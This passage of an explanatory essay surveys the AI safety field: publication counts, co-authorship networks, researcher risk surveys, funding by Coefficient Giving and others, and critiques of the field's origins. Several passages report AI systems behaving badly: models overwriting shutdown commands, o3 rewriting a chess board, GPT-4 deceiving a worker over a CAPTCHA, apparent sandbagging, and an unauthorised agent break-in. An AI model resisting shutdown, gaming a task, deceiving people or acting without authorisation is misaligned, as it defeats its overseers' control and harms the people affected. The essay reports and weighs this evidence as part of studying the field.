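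The totals understate the most recent work because the official records did not yet include papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2025. The 2.8 per cent is also an average over six years, so it doesn't show how fast the share was rising. The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed do show growth in the number of safety papers, but safety's share of AI research hasn't necessarily risen, because the whole field is growing too.

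### How the definition changes the share

Including the mixed papers raises safety's share from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broad definition that also counts the ethics papers, which brings the share to 6.3 per cent. Counting every paper that matched a keyword would raise it to more than 11 per cent, but many of those papers had little to do with safety or ethics.

These figures include papers on subjects other than accidents from advanced AI. The list of safety terms includes "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "reward hacking", but also "interpretability" (the study of how models work inside), "AI misuse" and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Papers on the last two are mostly about misuse, not accidents. A count restricted to accidents from systems near or beyond human level would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

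The line between safety and ethics is also somewhat arbitrary. Both lists include terms for transparency, and a paper on explaining a model's decisions could be counted in either group, depending on whether its abstract mentioned "explainability" or "algorithmic accountability". These word choices matter because the two groups are almost the same size.

On the other hand, Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, because these are not peer reviewed and often duplicate conference papers. They acknowledge that their method misses influential work in preprints, journals and companies' technical reports. It also excludes forum posts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a preprint, so their method would have missed it even if it had come out in 2020.

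A search limited to conferences can show that safety is now a regular subject in mainstream AI, but not that most safety research is mainstream, because almost all the venues searched are mainstream.

### Whether safety researchers work apart

Even a large number of papers could come from a separate group that publishes at the same conferences as everyone else. Roytburg and Miller have some evidence on this, although it concerns the gap between safety and ethics.

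The analysis covered the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the filtered collection, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Overall, 83.1 per cent of these links joined authors in the same camp. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5 per cent were with another safety author. The figure for ethics authors was 68.2 per cent.

It looks like a mistake for the overall figure to be higher than both of the others, but it isn't. A tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall figure, whereas it lowers the figures for both camps. Suppose that 100 ties involve a safety author:

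- 73.5 of them join two safety authors, and 26.5 join a safety author to an ethics author.
- Those 26.5 ties are also the 31.8 per cent of ethics authors' ties that lead outside their camp, so about 56.8 ties join two ethics authors.
- The overall share within a camp is then (73.5 + 56.8) / (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5), which is 83.1 per cent.

The numbers fit this explanation exactly only if every author belongs to one camp or the other, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51 per cent) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated these authors. The arithmetic suggests that they either left them out or assigned each to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure covers fewer than half of the authors in the network and omits those most likely to connect the camps.

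A single paper that mentions both safety and privacy gives an author a mixed record, so a mixed record doesn't necessarily mean that someone works in both fields. About 9.5 per cent of papers are mixed. If these were spread at random, an author of five papers would have roughly a 39 per cent chance of having at least one. Prolific authors are therefore likely to count as mixed whatever their main interest.

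Other results from the same study make the separation look weaker. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, only 46.5 per cent of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each camp, and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be connected this way to a safety author than to another ethics author.

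The two camps do seem somewhat separate. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about half of the ties would have been within one. But the safety camp in this study isn't the same as the existential risk community, because it includes anyone who has written two papers on recognising unfamiliar images, even if they have no opinion about extinction. The study is good evidence that people who study robustness and people who study fairness tend to have different collaborators, but it provides little evidence about how far the founders' group has merged with the rest of AI.

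### How many people work on safety

The same collection gives a rough headcount. Its 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors. The papers of 9,634 authors matched only safety terms, those of 7,264 matched only ethics terms, and those of the other 3,792 matched a mix of the two.

| Who counts as a safety researcher | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Authors with at least one match to a safety term | 13,426 |
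| Authors who matched only safety terms | 9,634 |
| Authors with two or more papers and some match to a safety term | 3,561 |
| Authors with two or more papers who matched only safety terms | 1,233 |

The largest figure is almost 11 times the smallest. It is too high for most purposes because it includes every student who helped with one relevant experiment and then moved on. The smallest excludes anyone who ever published a paper that also touched on ethics, so it is too low. Probably between 1,233 and 3,561 people have a continuing interest in the subject, although even they may have spent most of their time on other research.

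Even 1,233 people is a big change from 2014, when Stuart Russell could point to only four small institutes. Russell had in mind a narrower subject than the one Roytburg and Miller measured, so part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of research, but only a very narrow definition would remove all of it.

Author counts leave out people who rarely publish, and these are increasingly the people closest to the most capable systems. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts believes researchers at the leading companies have been publishing less and less at the main conferences. A company can expand its safety team while publishing fewer papers. Staff who test models before release or advise governments may never appear in these counts.

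### New venues and institutes

Institutions are easier to identify than researchers. Roytburg and Miller's list includes Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which is close to a dedicated safety conference. They wrote their study for another such conference, IASEAI, which covers both safe and ethical AI.

Safety conferences are still much smaller than the ethics conferences. SaTML accounts for 130 of the papers collected, while the two ethics conferences account for 1,473. Safety researchers have mostly published at general AI conferences, which is one reason their work now looks mainstream. Roytburg and Miller report that even IASEAI's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

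Russell's centre at Berkeley, the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the British and American government institutes are further signs of growth. But we can't measure how much research is done by counting institutions, because they can differ in size and in the work they do. A university centre may have only two professors, and a company team may spend its time on product testing or on problems that nobody else has considered.

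### What AI researchers think

Many researchers may be worried about advanced AI without working on it. The forecasting project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio. For 2016 and 2022, the last column gives the chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as reported in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. For 2023 and 2024, it gives the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

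| Survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have an even chance of beating humans at every task | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The clearest change is in how soon researchers expect advanced AI. In 2016 they expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do everything better and more cheaply than people, and by the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. That fits the idea that language models made an old danger seem close. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but some of it may be due to a different sample, because AI Impacts also went from inviting authors at two venues to six.

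Researchers' opinions about the danger changed less. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent in 2016, so many already thought it possible when Etzioni was reporting that experts weren't worried. The median was still 5 per cent in 2023, after the public letters and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation.

The median's increase from 5 to 10 per cent in 2024 may reflect only a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for 2023 as 16.2 per cent, and it rose only to 18.3 per cent in 2024. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and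 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether the wording of its questions affected the answers by asking about catastrophe in four ways. Three versions were directly about extinction or a similar disaster, and one was about the overall value of the future. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 10 per cent for one version and 5 per cent for the others. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and colleagues report that 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

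This is reasonably consistent for such a speculative question. But AI Impacts acknowledges that another survey, by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, found a median of only 2 per cent for a similar question.

The answers about dates were much less consistent. In 2024 researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts isn't sure why they were 56 years apart, according to Portfolio.

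The gap was wider still in 2023, when the dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, according to Korzekwa and colleagues. If researchers' forecasts can differ by half a century or more between two descriptions of nearly the same event, they probably don't have precise beliefs about the chance of extinction either. Their answers about extinction are better evidence that they take the possibility seriously than of how likely it is.

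### Who replied

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, down from 15 per cent the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents in the table.

A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply. If researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share holding that view would be about 34 per cent, not 51. Korzekwa and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That makes bias from differences AI Impacts could observe less likely, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

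*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much a self-selected group's answers can differ. The 2026 study put a version of the extinction question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the difference may come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys. The researchers were self-selected in the same way, since they chose whether to answer a long survey about AI's future, but presumably less strongly than people who came to an evening event on extinction.

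Even so, the replies show that a minimum of about 760 published AI researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance in 2024. The fear is therefore no longer confined to people outside AI, as Etzioni once claimed it was. The sample also under-represents the leading companies. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after it collected them, so they predate that year's accidents with AI agents.

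### Support for safety research

Researchers can want more safety research without expecting a disaster. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The 2021 report defined safety broadly, so some respondents may have been thinking about biased software or unreliable cars. The survey also found that 59 per cent supported reviewing work before publication if it might do harm. In 2023, Korzekwa and colleagues also found broad agreement that safety research should have a higher priority.

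The 2009 AAAI panel had also supported such research, but without sharing the fear that motivated it. Many researchers now share some of that fear, including many who are optimistic overall. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought very advanced AI was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

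Worry about AI isn't always worry about accidents. The main extinction question covers disasters that someone causes deliberately as well as ones that nobody wants. A Cybernews poll in October 2026 found that most respondents were chiefly concerned about how people might use AI (misuse) and how its spread might affect society (structural risk), according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

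About 30 per cent of the researchers in that poll thought it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced systems to develop more slowly. The Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, so its figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample. Although recent, the poll is weak evidence of how opinion has changed since 2024.

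### What "most work" means now

Whether existential risk researchers still do most of the work depends first on what counts as AI safety. If it includes robustness, interpretability and defence against jailbreaks, mainstream researchers almost certainly produce most of the peer-reviewed papers. Thousands of people wrote the 2,874 pure safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found, and very likely only a fraction of them came from the small community that existed in 2014.

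It is much less clear how much mainstream interest has grown in accidents from AI near or beyond the human level. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review doesn't settle this, because their search mostly missed the forums and institute reports where a good deal of the research on such accidents appears. Much of the remaining work happens inside companies, which publish only some of it. Defining the field this narrowly therefore makes the total smaller and leaves a larger share of it in places that nobody has counted properly.

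How much mainstream interest has grown also depends on who counts as an existential risk researcher. In 2010, a researcher who thought AI might well cause human extinction probably had some connection with Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institute. By 2024, about half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave such a disaster at least a 10 per cent chance. If people who write safety papers are at least as worried as their colleagues, much of the work now comes from mainstream AI researchers who take existential risk seriously.

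Researchers who take existential risk seriously may work on safety for other reasons. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still study reward hacking because it is an interesting problem or because an employer needs a better chatbot. Paper counts don't record people's reasons, and AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. To measure how much safety research is still motivated by existential risk, someone would have to ask the people who write safety papers why they do it.

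## Whether the field's origins still shape it, for better or worse

The people who founded the field may now write only a small share of its papers, but they and their donors pay for research, train newcomers and run the forums where people discuss results. Critics think this influence makes the research less reliable, draws attention away from people AI already harms, and spreads a dangerous ideology. Defenders point out that for years hardly anyone else was willing to do the work or pay for it.

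### How the community sustains itself

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept noticing a tightly clustered group at AI events that wasn't quite mainstream. When a cryptocurrency billionaire began giving the group large sums in 2022, she wanted to find out what it would become, as she explained in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She and four colleagues published the resulting study in the journal First Monday in 2024.

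Ahmed and colleagues call the group an "epistemic community", meaning its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it formed when people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism came together. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a close description of how a group works. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four activities:

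- Web forums and career advice introduce people to the ideas and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasting produces estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and so of how urgent the work is.
- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and its members discuss them on the forums.
- Prize competitions offer money to people who work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

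These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career in AI risk, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. Each step leads the student to more of the same people and ideas, though nobody has deceived them. Because members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

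The study explains how the community works, but it can't show how much of AI safety the community accounts for. Ahmed and colleagues chose places where the community gathers, and deliberately left out other groups that worry about AI's harms, leaving them for someone else to study. An engineer who tests driverless cars for distributional shift and has never heard of longtermism would not appear in it. The term "epistemic community" isn't a criticism in itself, since it could probably describe climate scientists too. Such a community becomes a problem if its members rely on trust and reputation when they should be checking each other's claims, a risk that *Epistemic Norms* also finds in the study.

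### Where the money comes from

The billionaire was Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 its Future Fund began paying for research, media projects, organisations and individuals. Ahmed told Hendrix that some grants let computer science professors take a term off teaching, and that the professors saw the money as ordinary funding and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. FTX went bankrupt that November, Bankman-Fried turned out to have committed an enormous fraud, and the fund dissolved in its first year.

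The community survived partly because it had an older, steadier source of money. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

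| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research, under Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Controlling AI systems that might be misaligned |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and tests that track AI's progress |
| An institute that Jacob Tsimerman is founding | $10 million to begin with | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

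Irving had been in the field for years, but Tsimerman comes from mathematics, where he has won the Fields Medal, one of its highest honours. Coefficient Giving approved his grant 12 days after first talking to him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list for people who want to give or receive grants, lets readers estimate Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding. Its figures are often guesses from public information, and it may count some money twice when one funder funds another.

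| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Three smaller funders | $6 million | $30 million |
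| Total | $541 million | $1,780 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 74 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. The table leaves out two small funders for which the bulletin gives only one figure, but including them would barely change these shares. Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation are the funders on the list most clearly outside effective altruism. Together they account for about 2 per cent of the total in 2025 and 15 per cent in 2026, though some of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to other subjects, such as biosecurity.

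But philanthropy is only part of the funding. Companies pay for their own safety teams, governments for their institutes, and ordinary research grants for much of the university work. If these sources together spend as much as the philanthropists, Coefficient Giving's share of all safety funding in 2026 would be about 28 per cent. The bulletin doesn't include an estimate of their spending, so the true share could be well above or below that.

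### A group that reviews and funds itself

A researcher in this field may ask a friend for funding, publish on a forum that friends run, and evaluate the products of a company where other friends work. Transformer gives several examples. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and hired staff from the leading companies and from organisations connected with effective altruism. Christiano now leads safety work at the American government's institute and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

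If most of the money comes from one source, even honest researchers have less reason to spend a year showing that the line of research their funders favour doesn't work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks something like this happened with mechanistic interpretability, a type of research on models' inner workings. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge partly to Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Researchers who had studied language models for longer complained that the newcomers ignored the main conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods.

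The field also does less of the checking that other sciences rely on. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. A person has to win the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

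*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong by comparing research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had also been hopeful, then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also seemed to have produced his longest "sentence", 16 signs about being given an orange, by signing until he got the orange rather than by using grammar.

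Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the evidence for scheming. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 decided to hire a worker online and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA. But a researcher suggested the hiring website and used it on the model's behalf. In another study, models answered dangerous questions wrongly after researchers told them to. The researchers presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities, but it is also what one would expect from a model that follows instructions.

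Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating these experiments with a harmless scenario, such as choosing which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as much, its wavering about shutdown would be weak evidence of a drive to survive. They allow that scheming is possible and accept some of the results, including that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a stronger program. But they worry that a "tight-knit community" that already expects dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

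The usual defence of publishing without peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning also isn't very reliable, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT, and most machine learning researchers now post papers online before anyone has reviewed them. The field's close ties arose partly because, for close to a decade, so few people worked on these problems that the same ones founded the organisations, advised the donors and hired each other.

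People inside the community also disagree more than outsiders might infer, as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found from interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and 2024. Ben Garfinkel was working at Bostrom's institute when he made his objection about aeroplane windows, and Summerfield and his colleagues worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose research Irving had led.

Urgency is a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't justify leaving out a control condition, which takes only days. Terrace was an insider, and he found the mistake just by recording everything and considering a duller explanation. *Epistemic Norms* proposes similar rules, such as requiring researchers to share their materials so that strangers can challenge their results. Summerfield and colleagues say the field already has high standards for releasing data and code.

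Since their paper appeared, the break-in at Hugging Face has shown that AI agents can do serious unauthorised things without a researcher inventing a blackmail scenario. It doesn't settle whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they deliberately hide a goal. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's agents. Critics can reasonably object that his organisation depends on the same donor as much of the field does, but few people outside the field had spent years preparing for such a case.

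### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They worried that the more time and money politicians, journalists and donors spend on a speculative disaster, the less they have for people who lose a job or a loan because of a biased program.

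Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if it changes what people pay attention to and present harms get less attention as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both conditions. Investment in AI did rise as talk of extinction spread, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk had caused the investment, more investment wouldn't necessarily mean less concern for present harms.

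Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three 2024 experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

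The catastrophe stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

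This is good evidence against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop caring about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is weaker evidence about governments and foundations. A participant can give both dangers a score of 9, but a minister has to divide limited time between them.

The evidence about institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, issued at the height of the talk about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. But at Britain's summit the following month, three of the four round tables about risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that non-profits connected with effective altruism spent $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress, and asked how much attention this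 took from other views.

Humanity AI, which supports public-interest work on AI, gave more than $18 million in one round, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Resolution alone received almost nine times as much. The two kinds of work have very unequal funding, but that doesn't mean one lost money to the other. Tuna and Moskovitz might not have paid for research on biased software even if they had never heard of existential risk.

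Some critics add that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and directs regulators towards the distant future. The companies didn't invent the worry, since Wiener and Yudkowsky wrote about it long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but they can still exploit it. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible builder that has to build it first. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies profit from every frightening result.

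### The charge against the founding ideology

A more fundamental criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement that they both now oppose. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward, in different ways, to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and settlements in space.

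They argue that the drive to build general AI grew out of these ideologies, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics, and that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes from that tradition are still widespread in the movement. In their view, companies talk about safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can work out safety procedures.

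Torres explained to Hendrix how the concept of existential risk fits into this:

1. An existential catastrophe, as the movement defines it, includes any outcome in which humanity fails to reach its full potential.
2. The movement's writers have often understood that potential as a future of enhanced or digital beings spread across space.
3. They count these successors as part of humanity, so our own species could disappear without what they call human extinction.
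4. Preventing existential catastrophe could therefore mean bringing about a future that most people would reject and have had no say in.

The first step has some support in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. What counts as a loss of potential depends on what one hopes for, and the people who wrote about it were a narrow group.

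Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the acronym treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a programme. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Both believe that AI will decide much of the future, but blaming either man for the other's views would be as odd as blaming Republicans for Democrats' policies because both parties believe in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

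Torres also objects to arguments that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the deaths of many living people. Brennan answers that moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases, that longtermists mostly regard this conclusion as a paradox to be avoided, and that they haven't acted on it. People who work on AI risk generally expect advanced AI within decades and think the danger is substantial. They may be wrong about AI, but wanting to prevent such a danger doesn't require caring about trillions of future people. Caring about people who aren't born yet is also ordinary in climate policy.

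The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work that helps people alive today. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) claims that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. This is the funder's own estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with a philosophy that sacrifices present people for future ones.

The charge undermines research on accidents much less than it undermines the movement's hopes for the future. An AI system that escaped its operators and killed people would be a disaster under anyone's idea of a good future. Omohundro's views about space also have no bearing on whether he was right that an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. A history of ideas can't show by itself whether the attitudes of eugenicists are still widespread among people working today. Torres accepts that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or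 don't know about them.

Torres's criticism of how the companies began is better supported. People who thought superintelligence would be the most important event in history helped to start several of them, and Torres told Hendrix that Yudkowsky had played an integral part in getting DeepMind founded and funded. The Singularity Institute had itself set out to build advanced AI. One can think that people who feared a technology should have been slower to help create it without bringing up eugenics. Their defenders can say that others would have built it anyway, since much of the underlying research came from universities and Google, but nobody can test that claim.

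### How much influence can be traced

The influence on staff is easiest to see in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. It began as a side project of students connected with Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative. According to Coefficient Giving, which made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, the first group had five fellows. MATS now takes several groups of about 100 a year, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving mentions in a footnote that his wife works at MATS.

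That 80 per cent is the share of MATS fellows who went into safety, so it doesn't measure how many safety researchers came from MATS. As a rough estimate, two groups a year would produce about 160 new safety researchers annually if fellows kept staying at the same rate. Roytburg and Miller's counts suggest that at most a few thousand authors have a continuing interest in the subject, so a few years of MATS could supply a sizeable part of the field. But authors and staff are different groups, and neither figure gives the share of current safety staff who came through the founding network. Measuring that would require asking the safety teams at companies, universities and government institutes how their members came to the work.

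Some topics clearly come from the field's early work. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had told them not to. The experiment is new, but the question of whether an AI would resist being shut down comes from Omohundro and *Corrigibility*. Research on scheming and on AI that seeks power has a similar origin. Work on noisy data and changed conditions, which makes up a large part of the peer-reviewed literature, mostly has other origins.

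Donors also influence topics directly. In 2025 Coefficient Giving published a list of research directions it wanted to fund, and its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. Researchers who needed money had a good reason to pick something on the list. Paper counts don't show what share of topics donors account for, because they don't record who paid for the work or suggested the question.

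*Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose an open problem in whatever language "already feels like home", and a public collection of computer-checked proofs includes verdicts on submitted solutions. A mathematician could do this work without having an opinion about extinction. For mentors, the guide recommends MATS; for fellowships, Christiano's centre, Russell's centre and Resolution; and for funding, Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund and the British government's institute. An outsider who follows this advice may well work on a new problem, but will probably depend on the founders' network for supervision and a salary.

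An engineer who joins a company to make its chatbot follow instructions, or a doctoral student who studies robust image recognition in an ordinary computer science department, might never meet anyone from that network. MATS's figures and the study by Ahmed and colleagues don't include such people. Without a count of how many newcomers arrive by each route, nobody can say which is typical.
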